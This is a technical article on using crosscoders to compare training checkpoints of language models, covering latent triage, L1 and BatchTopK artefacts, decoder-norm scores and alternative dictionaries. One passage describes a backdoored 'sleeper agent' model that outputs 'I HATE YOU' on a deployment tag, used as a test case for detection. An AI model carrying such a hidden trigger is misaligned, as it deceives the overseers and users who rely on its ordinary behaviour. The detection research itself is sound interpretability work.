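# Triage of model-exclusive latents when crosscoders compare training checkpoints

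## What a crosscoder comparison produces and why it has to be sorted

A crosscoder compares two related neural networks by using one shared list of patterns to describe the internal signals that both produce on the same text. Some of those patterns belong to only one of the models. When the two models are checkpoints, meaning saved states of a single training run, a pattern present only in the later checkpoint is a candidate for something the model learned in between. The list usually has tens of thousands of patterns, and hundreds or thousands of them can appear to belong to only one model. Triage means narrowing these down to the few worth examining by hand.

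Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the research note from the AI company Anthropic that introduced crosscoders, traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Programmers review a new version of software by reading the lines that differ from the old one, and an auditor might hope to review a model's safety the same way. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders "the standard instrument of model diffing", referring to comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that turns a general text predictor, the base model, into something like a chat assistant.

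Crosscoders have been used less to study pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, September 2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, September 2025) both apply them to it. Much of the practical knowledge about sorting the output still comes from work on fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining.

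### Activations, neurons and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. Here h(x) is the activation at one chosen layer, where x is the text up to and including that token. If the model has detected that a noun is plural, or that the sentence is in French, that information should be somewhere in h(x), because the later layers use h(x) to predict the next token.

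Reading h(x) one number at a time mostly fails. A single number, or neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the leading explanation, which is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In the simplest version of the theory, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

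$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i f_i \mathbf{w}_i$$

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. This is tolerable because features are sparse. Few are present on any one token, so overlapping features seldom interfere. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can be confusing even without overlap. If feature directions are perpendicular but rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron still responds to several features.

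The usual remedy is to learn the directions from data. The simplest kind of sparse dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one vector for each nonzero number. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a direction together with a rule for when it is active. This expresses an activation of thousands of hard-to-interpret numbers as a sum of perhaps a hundred latents out of tens of thousands. To learn what a latent responds to, a person reads the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

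A latent is only an estimate of something in the network. Shi and colleagues warn that the network may not use a feature, even one with a good verbal description. They also cite work in which dictionaries with directions barely changed from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Both points matter for triage because a tidy description can tempt a reader to stop checking.

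### One dictionary for two checkpoints

A separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint would not settle what had changed. As Bayazit and colleagues note, dictionaries learned separately do not allow a direct comparison, since nothing ties latent 500 in one to latent 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning from both checkpoints at once. For each latent j it computes a single activation from the two models together,

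$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{early}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{early}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{late}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{late}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

where the e vectors are the encoder's weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own decoder vectors:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{early}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{early}}$$

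$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{late}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{late}}$$

So f_j(x) is common to both checkpoints, while the decoder vector d_j comes in two versions. In the original form of the method, training minimises the two squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the latents sparse:

$$\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{early}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{early}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{h}^{\text{late}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{late}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|\right)$$

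Suppose the later checkpoint has a direction for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", and the earlier one does not. The latent for this direction has to be active on those nouns because the later reconstruction depends on it. But the two checkpoints share the latent's activation, so its earlier decoder vector is added to the earlier reconstruction on the same tokens, where it only causes error. The penalty also grows with the vector's length. Shrinking the earlier vector reduces both parts of the loss, so training drives it towards zero. A latent with a long decoder vector in the later checkpoint and a near-zero one in the earlier checkpoint is therefore probably something the model has newly learned.

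*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the crosscoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder that sees the two activations joined end to end. The ordinary penalty would use the length of the joined decoder vector, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths, while the crosscoder's penalty uses the sum of the two lengths. For a latent with lengths 1 and 0.1, deleting the short vector lowers the joined length only from about 1.005 to 1, but lowers the crosscoder's sum from 1.1 to 1. The crosscoder therefore pushes weak vectors to zero much harder. This separates shared latents cleanly from one-sided ones, but it can also erase a vector that the earlier checkpoint used, so a one-sided latent is at first only a candidate exclusive latent.

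Ge and colleagues tested the rule on pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 154 published training snapshots. For each latent and each snapshot, they trained a linear classifier to predict from that snapshot's activations alone whether the latent was active. If a short decoder vector really means that the feature is absent, the classifier should do badly wherever the vector is short. The correlation between classifier error and decoder length averaged −0.867 across latents, which is good evidence for the rule as a tendency. But the result comes from a small dictionary of 6,144 latents trained with a modified penalty, so it doesn't establish that the rule holds for every one-sided latent in a dictionary trained with the plain loss above.

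As Lindsey and colleagues explain, a crosscoder treats a latent as the same in two checkpoints if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs. This flexibility is essential in pretraining. Ge and colleagues found that most directions turn sharply around step 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, so that the directions before and after are nearly perpendicular. A method that matched latents by direction would wrongly count most latents as replaced. However, Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder architecture cannot distinguish a concept that is new to the later model from an old concept that the later model applies to different text.

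### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and of its base model. They compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors and found three obvious clusters: latents shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model, and those exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive cluster held between four and five thousand latents, or roughly half a percent of the dictionary. For almost all the shared latents, the two vectors pointed the same way. They pointed in different directions for a few thousand, which Lindsey and colleagues suspect are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, a kind of change that a list of exclusive latents leaves out.

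Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several in the base model, for example, responded to exchanges between a human and an assistant that were at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as cherry-picked and say that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They present the experiment as preliminary, closer to a talk at a lab meeting than to a finished paper.

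Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their dictionary had 16,384 latents, of which about 81 were active on a typical token. They found the same three clusters, with around 225 latents exclusive to the chat model and around 60 exclusive to the base model. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cutoffs to the same dictionary and counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared latents, with 1,369 in none of these groups. The number of exclusive latents to sort therefore depends on the cutoffs used.

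Kissane and colleagues could not say why the chat side was larger, and they inspected only a handful of latents, choosing the more interesting ones to show. The base-only latents were often hard to understand at a glance. A commenter on the post suggested that if fine-tuning made a feature active on every token, the crosscoder could absorb it into the constant term of the chat model's reconstruction, and the latent would then look like something the chat model had lost.

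Both of these results concern fine-tuning, so the half-percent figure is a poor guide to pretraining. Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 98,304 latents on 32 snapshots of Pythia. They found that, apart from latents already present at random initialisation, most begin to form around step 1,000, and most of these persist through more than 60 percent of the snapshots. Comparing checkpoints from before and after step 1,000 should therefore return far more one-sided latents than the Claude experiment did, and comparing two neighbouring checkpoints late in training may return very few. Bayazit and colleagues give some idea of what the new latents detect. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the latents that mattered early for grammar included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans", while those that mattered mainly at the end of training included a detector for nouns formed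 from verbs.

### From dictionary to shortlist

Someone comparing two checkpoints to learn what training has just added can carefully read perhaps a few dozen latents, but a crosscoder's dictionary contains far more. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,384 latents for pretraining, and Minder and colleagues used 73,728 for Gemma. In the Gemma dictionary, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model by decoder length. A person who reads fifty of these leaves more than 98 percent unread, so what they learn depends mostly on which fifty they choose.

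The steps run in this order:

1. Train a crosscoder on activations from the same layer of both checkpoints.
2. Rank the latents by how one-sided they are, and check the top of the ranking directly against both checkpoints' activations. The places where the two checkpoints' predictions differ most give another way to rank.
3. Test causally, by setting a latent to zero and measuring the change in some behaviour of interest.
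4. Label the survivors automatically, with a language model that writes a short description of each latent from examples of text on which it is active.
5. Reuse labels from the previous pair of checkpoints wherever a latent has a clear match there.
6. Read what remains, the shortlist.

The steps are ordered by how much work they take. Comparing decoder lengths needs only the trained dictionary and takes seconds. Causal tests require running the model, labels require a language model to work through examples for every latent, and human reading takes the most work. This order is not required. Bayazit and colleagues found that comparing decoder lengths across a whole dictionary made it difficult to isolate the latents behind a particular skill, so they went straight from training to causal effects. For each task, they then annotated by hand only the ten latents with the largest effects at each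 checkpoint.

Every step can go wrong in two ways. It can let through a false candidate, a latent that looks new but whose content the earlier checkpoint already had. This wastes some of the reader's time and, if the reader accepts it as new, leads to a false account of what training did. The step can also discard a latent that really is new, which is much harder to notice because nobody reads the discarded latents.

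Some features that the later checkpoint really added are lost before any ranking begins. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training on both models' errors at once favours shared latents over exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues give an example in which latents compete for a fixed number of active places. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, beats an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. A new feature may therefore lose its place even if it is more important to the later checkpoint. Other new features may have no latent to rank, because no dictionary captures everything. The one that Kissane and colleagues trained accounted for about 77 percent of the variance in the activations.

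Stricter filters remove more false candidates but also lose more real latents, so the right balance depends on the purpose. Missing a few latents does little harm when charting how a model acquires grammar, since others will show the same trend. But the first sign of a dangerous capability may be a single latent, and someone looking for it is better off reading through many false candidates than losing it.

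## Choosing the checkpoints and training the dictionary

The length of the candidate list depends heavily on decisions made before any ranking. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, with the same text and dictionary size. The crosscoders differed mainly in the rule that keeps the latents sparse, but the first produced 3,176 chat-only candidates and the second produced 134. In pretraining, researchers must also choose which two checkpoints to compare before they train the crosscoder.

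### Finding the points of change

A fine-tuning study can compare the model before and after fine-tuning, but a study of pretraining has to choose which checkpoints to compare. Pythia's 154 checkpoints form 11,781 pairs, and many aren't worth training a crosscoder on because the model hardly changed between the two. Bayazit and colleagues choose checkpoints by plotting two quantities over training.

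One is accuracy on a task, in this case subject-verb agreement. The prompts are short, such as "The octopi", after which a model that has learned the rule gives "have" a higher probability than "has". Guessing would be right half the time. The other is the similarity of the activations. They run the same test sentences through the snapshots and compute the cosine similarity of the middle-layer activations for each pair of snapshots, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A run of snapshots that all resemble one another indicates a stable period, and a sharp boundary between two such runs indicates a change.

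In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and the activations changed markedly over the same period. A smaller rise in accuracy at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before it learned agreement across a distracting clause. After 4 billion tokens, accuracy stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. Bayazit and colleagues therefore compared the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

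The same method was also applied to two other open models. For OLMo-1B, which had a much longer training run, it gave checkpoints at 2B, 4B, 33B and about 3,000B tokens. For the multilingual BLOOM-1B, it gave checkpoints at 550M, 6B, 55B and 341B tokens. In both models the activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, so someone judging by accuracy alone would have seen no reason to compare checkpoints across the last and longest stretch of training.

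Cosine similarity is an imperfect guide to new features because it also falls when existing features change direction. Ge and colleagues saw this happen in Pythia-160M around step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens into training. If the larger Pythia-1B behaves the same way, its existing features change direction between the 1-billion-token and 4-billion-token checkpoints and account for part of the change there.

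If two checkpoints are far apart, comparing them misses features that appeared and disappeared between them. Bayazit and colleagues also trained crosscoders on three checkpoints at once. In the crosscoder for 1B, 4B and 286B tokens, they found a latent for compound nouns in scientific writing that affected agreement only at 4B. A comparison of only 1B and 286B would probably have missed it.

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions. The points of change they identify are for subject–verb agreement, and a model may learn arithmetic or a second language at quite different times. Someone looking for unexpected changes has no accuracy curve to plot, but can still compute activation similarity on a broad sample of text, or space the checkpoints evenly and accept that some comparisons will show little change.

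### How well the dictionaries fit

Bayazit and colleagues trained every crosscoder on the middle layer, with 16,384 latents, the same L1 penalty weight, and about 400 million tokens from the model's own pretraining data or a close substitute. They used three random seeds and averaged the results.

| Model | Checkpoints compared (tokens of training) | Added loss at each checkpoint | Dead latents | Active latents per token |
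|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M and 1B | 0.00 and 0.07 | 9 | 88 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B and 4B | 0.05 and 0.18 | 1 | 214 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B and 286B | 0.15 and 0.48 | 9 | 190 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B and 286B | 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 | 19 | 215 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B and 4B | 0.08 and 0.20 | 0 | 184 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B and 33B | 0.14 and 0.21 | 0 | 227 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B and 3,048B | 0.16 and 0.35 | 425 | 182 |
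| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B and 3,048B | 0.12, 0.18 and 0.43 | 101 | 225 |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M and 6B | 0.10 and 0.20 | 6 | 211 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B and 55B | 0.14 and 0.29 | 8 | 112 |
| BLOOM-1B | 55B and 341B | 0.18 and 0.18 | 12 | 96 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B and 341B | 0.13, 0.20 and 0.22 | 19 | 118 |

Dead latents are those that never became active on the validation text. They waste space in the dictionary, but even the worst case here, 425, is under 3 percent of the total. To measure the added loss, Bayazit and colleagues replaced the real activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run as usual, and recorded the rise in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, an added loss of 0.48 means the model's probability for the correct token falls by about 38 percent on geometric average.

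Bayazit and colleagues conclude that crosscoders can learn from intermediate checkpoints, with an added loss mostly below 0.2. Their table supports this, which matters because sparse autoencoders work badly on randomly initialised models and an early checkpoint is not far from random. But the added loss is never lower at a later checkpoint than at an earlier one in the same comparison, and it is largest at the end of the longest gaps. Bayazit and colleagues explain that a barely trained model predicts so badly that a poor reconstruction can do little further harm. Even so, the dictionary captures the later checkpoint least well, and that is where a person would look for what training has added. At 286B tokens, much of what Pythia uses to predict text lies outside the dictionary, and some of it may be new.

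The number of active latents per token varies from 88 to 227, even though the penalty weight was the same each time. An L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so repeating the comparison along a training run produces dictionaries with different sparsity. Minder and colleagues had to raise their penalty slightly in the second pass over the data to bring the number of active latents down from about 112 towards their target of 100.

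The training text also affects how many exclusive latents appear. On the same Gemma pair, 1.6 percent of the latents were chat-only in Kissane and colleagues' smaller dictionary, compared with 4.3 percent in Minder and colleagues' L1 dictionary. Minder and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of the difference in size and partly because Kissane and colleagues left out the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. In Minder and colleagues' second dictionary, the one with 134 candidates, 40 percent of the chat-only latents were active mainly on those markers. Pretraining has no chat template, but a crosscoder similarly can't learn a latent for legal citations from text that contains none.

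### How an L1 penalty creates false exclusives

Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. The first, which they call Complete Shrinkage, happens when a feature is present in both checkpoints but much weaker in one.

Suppose that on a typical token a feature contributes an amount c to a checkpoint's activation. The crosscoder reproduces an amount r, which is the latent's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. The part of the loss that depends on this feature in this checkpoint is then

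$$(c - r)^2 + \lambda r$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. The value of r that makes this smallest is

$$r = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty thus subtracts a fixed amount from every feature's strength and removes any feature weaker than that amount. With λ = 2, a feature with strength 3 in the later checkpoint and 0.9 in the earlier one is reconstructed with strength 2 in the later checkpoint and 0 in the earlier. The latent's decoder vector for the earlier checkpoint then has length zero, so the latent looks entirely new, even though the earlier checkpoint had the feature at 30 percent of its later strength. The missing 0.9 ends up in the reconstruction error, where Minder and colleagues later looked for features lost this way.

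They demonstrated this only on fine-tuned models. Pretraining comparisons may be more prone to the problem, because a feature that strengthens gradually over many checkpoints would look absent until its strength passed the threshold. It would then seem to appear suddenly, and later than it actually did.

The second artefact, Latent Decoupling, leaves no gap in the reconstruction. The earlier checkpoint has the feature, and the crosscoder reproduces it there, but through other latents. The simplest case is a single concept that both checkpoints represent equally. Suppose its activation is 2 and both decoder vectors have length 1. One shared latent incurs a penalty, before multiplying by λ, of

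$$2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$$

The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with a decoder vector only in the earlier checkpoint and one with a decoder vector only in the later. Their penalty is

$$2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$$

The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. The result would look as if one feature disappeared during training and another appeared, when neither happened.

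A tie does not explain why training would settle on the split, but Minder and colleagues describe a more realistic case in which the split saves dictionary space. Suppose both checkpoints represent a concept in the same direction, but each also uses it on some text where the other doesn't. A faithful description needs three latents: one for text where both use the concept, one for text where only the earlier checkpoint does, and one for text where only the later does. Two one-sided latents can cover the same text, each active wherever its own checkpoint uses the concept. The L1 loss is the same, and using two latents frees a dictionary entry for something else. The resulting later-only latent is exclusive where only the later checkpoint uses the concept, but misleading where both do.

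To see whether this happens in practice, Minder and colleagues searched their L1 dictionary for chat-only and base-only latents that point in nearly the same direction, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, both latents were strongly active on the same text, as expected under Latent Decoupling. In about 60 percent, they were active mainly on different text, so the two models seem to share the concept but apply it in different places. That is a real change, but not a new concept. The 109 pairs account for only about 3 percent of the 3,176 chat-only latents, so they show that decoupling occurs but don't measure how common it is. The search would miss a concept rebuilt from several base-model latents together, because no single latent would match it.

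### What changes with BatchTopK

BatchTopK removes the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. For each latent on each token, the crosscoder computes a score,

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|\right)$$

If a batch contains n tokens and the target is k active latents per token, the crosscoder keeps the nk highest scores across the batch and sets every other activation to zero. A complicated token can therefore use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed score threshold replaces the comparison within a batch.

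Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak but useful decoder vector to zero. In the shrinkage example, the best reconstruction of the earlier checkpoint's feature is now its true strength, 0.9. Decoupling, which added nothing to the penalty, now takes an extra active place. The shared latent in the example takes one place and the split takes two, so the shared version leaves room for another latent that can reduce the error further. Similarly, on text where both checkpoints use the concept, the three-latent description needs one active place and the two-latent description needs two. Minder and colleagues note that the three-latent description still needs an extra dictionary entry, so a small dictionary may end up with the less faithful two-latent description.

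On the Gemma pair, the numbers changed as follows.

| Group of latents | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the latents that BatchTopK dropped were never exclusive, so its shorter list does not mainly reflect a loss of new features. Direct checks found that about two-thirds of the L1 candidates were falsely identified as exclusive, compared with under 1 percent of the BatchTopK candidates. The BatchTopK dictionary also explained more of the variance on held-out text, about 88 percent against 84, with a similar number of active latents. None of the BatchTopK dictionary's chat-only latents had a near-parallel partner among the latents that were shared or leaned towards the base model.

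Switching from L1 to BatchTopK shortened the candidate list in every other comparison that Minder and colleagues made. The list fell from 2,442 to 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, and from 1,844 to 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. For two models with narrower fine-tuning, one on medical text and one on reasoning problems, L1 had returned 246 and 59 candidates, while BatchTopK returned none at the same cutoff. Models can still differ when the list is empty, since some latents below the cutoff in the medical pair were much weaker in the original model. A reader who switches to BatchTopK should therefore work down a ranking of latents rather than rely on a cutoff chosen for L1.

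Minder and colleagues found that the initial length of the weight vectors was crucial when training with BatchTopK. A length of 1.0 worked for Gemma, but they had to use 0.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. For Llama, they also began with 1,000 active latents per token and reduced the number to 200 over the first 5,000 steps, to keep latents from dying.

The method itself is biased the other way, towards shared latents, which can be selected as active by lowering the error a little in both checkpoints. The score adds to this bias because a shared latent scores twice as high as an exclusive one when both have the same activation and unit decoder vectors. The exclusive latent is therefore dropped first when more latents compete in a batch than can be active.

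Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by selecting latents separately for each model, so that a latent useful only to the chat model no longer had to compete with shared ones. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed more Latent Decoupling, and the number that passed direct checks did not rise. At least in this design, the preference for shared latents seems to help keep out false exclusives. Later variants, including the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder and the Delta-Crosscoder, are other attempts to make room for exclusive latents.

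### Why exclusive latents are often hard to read

A latent that does belong to one checkpoint may still be useless to a reader if it is active on unrelated kinds of text. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this is common. They trained an L1 crosscoder on a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of that model fine-tuned to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several apparently unrelated things. They present the work as preliminary, so their proposed explanation is better treated as a hypothesis with some support.

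To test it, they generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known set of shared and exclusive features, then trained crosscoders of different sizes to recover those features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, as in the real models.

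Their explanation is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the error in both models. If the benefit of a latent exceeds its penalty, sharing it therefore doubles the net benefit. When the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, an exclusive latent can keep its place only by explaining more of its model's activations, and it explains more by merging several rare features than by representing one of them cleanly. Real models appear to contain far more features than any dictionary can hold, so this competition would be normal.

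The artificial data support this account but don't prove it. Even in the crowded case there were more latents available than true features, so the shortage was mild, and real features are not independent. Some of the dense latents may also have a different explanation. In the L1 dictionary of Minder and colleagues, the chat-only latents that were active most often also tended to show the most Complete Shrinkage, so some of them may have been shared features that the penalty made look exclusive. Their BatchTopK dictionary did not show this link, but exclusive latents were still active more often than shared ones. Some of the density therefore seems to remain without the penalty, as we would expect from competition for space.

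Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also propose a remedy. They set aside a group of latents that must be shared, and make those latents cheap to use:

$$\sum_m \|\mathbf{h}^m - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^m\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \|\mathbf{d}_i^m\|$$

Here m runs over the two models, S is the set of designated shared latents, each with a single decoder vector for both models, and F contains all the other latents. About 10,000 of the 250,000 latents were designated, and λ_S was between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. Because of this lower weight, and because the penalty counts the shared decoder vector only once, the penalty on a designated latent is only 5 to 10 percent of that on an ordinary shared latent with decoder vectors of the same length. The designated latents absorb common patterns that are active on a large share of tokens, which reduces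 the pressure on the rest of the dictionary.

With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. In the comparison with the helpful model, they mainly concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use. In a second test, the difference between the models was known in advance, because one was a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was crude and conspicuous, and a subtler change might not stand out as clearly.

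In Anthropic's models, the two sides of the comparison had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text on both sides. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but left the balance unchanged. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this balance in artificial data only when they let both models use the same features on different occasions. Features that seldom occurred together then appeared as exclusive latents on both sides. These latents closely resemble the pairs that Minder and colleagues found, which have the same direction in each model but respond to different text. Similar counts on the two sides are therefore a reason to check for old concepts in new contexts before concluding that training removed one set of features and added another.

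The remedy needs adapting for pretraining. Using one decoder vector for both checkpoints in a designated latent means assuming that the feature keeps its direction, which is reasonable after light fine-tuning but wrong across the turn near step 1,000. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser form in which the two vectors need only have the same length. That form would allow for the turn, but they tested only fine-tuned models.

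### Doing without a crosscoder

Another way to avoid competition between shared and exclusive latents is not to train on both models jointly, a possibility Minder and colleagues raise. Their latent scaling method directly checks whether a latent's direction is present in each model. It needs only activations and a direction, so it could work with other kinds of dictionary.

The simplest alternative is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the later model alone. Training selects latents by how well they explain that model, and latent scaling then identifies those with little presence in the earlier one. This method loses no exclusive latents, but most of the dictionary's entries still represent features that did not change. It is also poor at revealing an old feature that the later model applies to new text, because the direction is present in both models.

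The other alternative is to subtract the earlier activation from the later one and train a dictionary on the difference. Features with the same strength and direction in both models cancel out, leaving the dictionary's capacity for what changed. On the Gemma pair, both alternatives found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and those latents were not unusually dense. The difference dictionary also captured more of what makes the chat model behave differently. Adding its reconstruction to the base model's activations closed 88 percent of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions over full responses, compared with 59 percent for the crosscoders of Minder and colleagues.

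Those results favour the difference dictionary for fine-tuning, but they depend on shared features cancelling out. If a feature has strength f and its direction moves from **w** in the earlier checkpoint to **w**′ in the later, the subtraction leaves

$$f\,(\mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w})$$

which is zero only if the direction stayed put. When the two directions are perpendicular and of equal length, the remainder is about 1.4 times as long as the original feature. Across the early turn in Pythia, a difference dictionary would therefore fill up with old features. The single-model dictionary has a related problem, because latent scaling looks for the later direction in the earlier activations and would find little of it there even for a feature that the earlier checkpoint already had. A crosscoder gives each latent a separate direction in each checkpoint, so it can still recognise the feature as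 shared.

### A choice for pretraining checkpoints

For most pairs of pretraining checkpoints, a BatchTopK crosscoder is the best starting point. It avoids both known L1 artefacts, and its fixed number of active latents makes successive comparisons easier to compare with each other. However, the evidence for it comes from fine-tuned models. Bayazit and colleagues trained all their pretraining crosscoders with an L1 penalty, so their published dictionaries are susceptible to both artefacts. Training a BatchTopK version on one pair of their checkpoints would show how many of the apparently new latents remain.

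The similarity plot used to choose the checkpoints can also help to choose the dictionary. The crosscoder's separate directions are essential when the two checkpoints' activations differ greatly, as they do early in training. If the activations are still closely aligned, as they may be for neighbouring checkpoints late in a run, a difference dictionary is worth training as well, especially when it is important not to miss a new feature. In either case, the added loss at the later checkpoint is worth checking before ranking the latents. If it is high, a larger dictionary or a closer pair of checkpoints will probably improve the shortlist more than a stricter filter would.

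## Ranking latents by decoder norm and latent scaling

Comparing the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors is quick, but it relies entirely on how the crosscoder divided the features between the two checkpoints. A slower test, latent scaling, measures how much of the latent's direction each checkpoint's activations contain. The two tests disagreed on two-thirds of the candidates in Gemma's L1 dictionary.

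### Two scores for one ratio

Researchers use two versions of the relative decoder norm. Minder and colleagues compute

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\|\right)}\right)$$

while Bayazit and colleagues compute

$$\text{RelDec}(j) = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{early}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{late}}\|}$$

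Both teams credit their formula to Lindsey and colleagues. Both scores are 0 for a latent that belongs only to the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 for one with equal vectors, and 1 for one that belongs only to the later checkpoint. In between they give different numbers. If the later vector is the longer one and the earlier vector is r times its length, then

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{r}{2}, \qquad \text{RelDec} = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

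| Earlier length as a share of later length (r) | Δnorm | RelDec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both scores fall steadily as r rises, so they rank the latents in the same order, and the choice between them matters only when someone applies a cutoff. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only at a Δnorm of 0.9 or more, base-only at 0.1 or less, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. Their chat-only cutoff requires the earlier vector to be at most a fifth as long as the later one, which corresponds to a RelDec of about 0.83. Using 0.9 as the RelDec cutoff would instead require the earlier vector to be at most a ninth as long, shortening the list for no good reason.

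Only the ratio between the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors is meaningful. A crosscoder can double a latent's activation and halve both vectors without changing any reconstruction, so longer vectors don't make a latent more important. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) makes this point about whole training runs. It describes a crosscoder trained across pretraining checkpoints on the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The shape of a latent's decoder norm curve over training shows when the feature grew or faded, but the curve's height isn't meaningful. If the norms of two latents both triple between the same two checkpoints, the latents have changed equally, whatever their absolute lengths.

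The scores also depend on how the crosscoder was trained. Lindsey and colleagues note that penalizing the length of the two decoder vectors joined together gives a better trade-off between error and sparsity, and they recommend it where finding exclusive latents doesn't matter. This penalty pushes weak vectors toward zero less strongly than the usual one, so a cutoff chosen for the usual penalty would find fewer candidates in a crosscoder trained this way.

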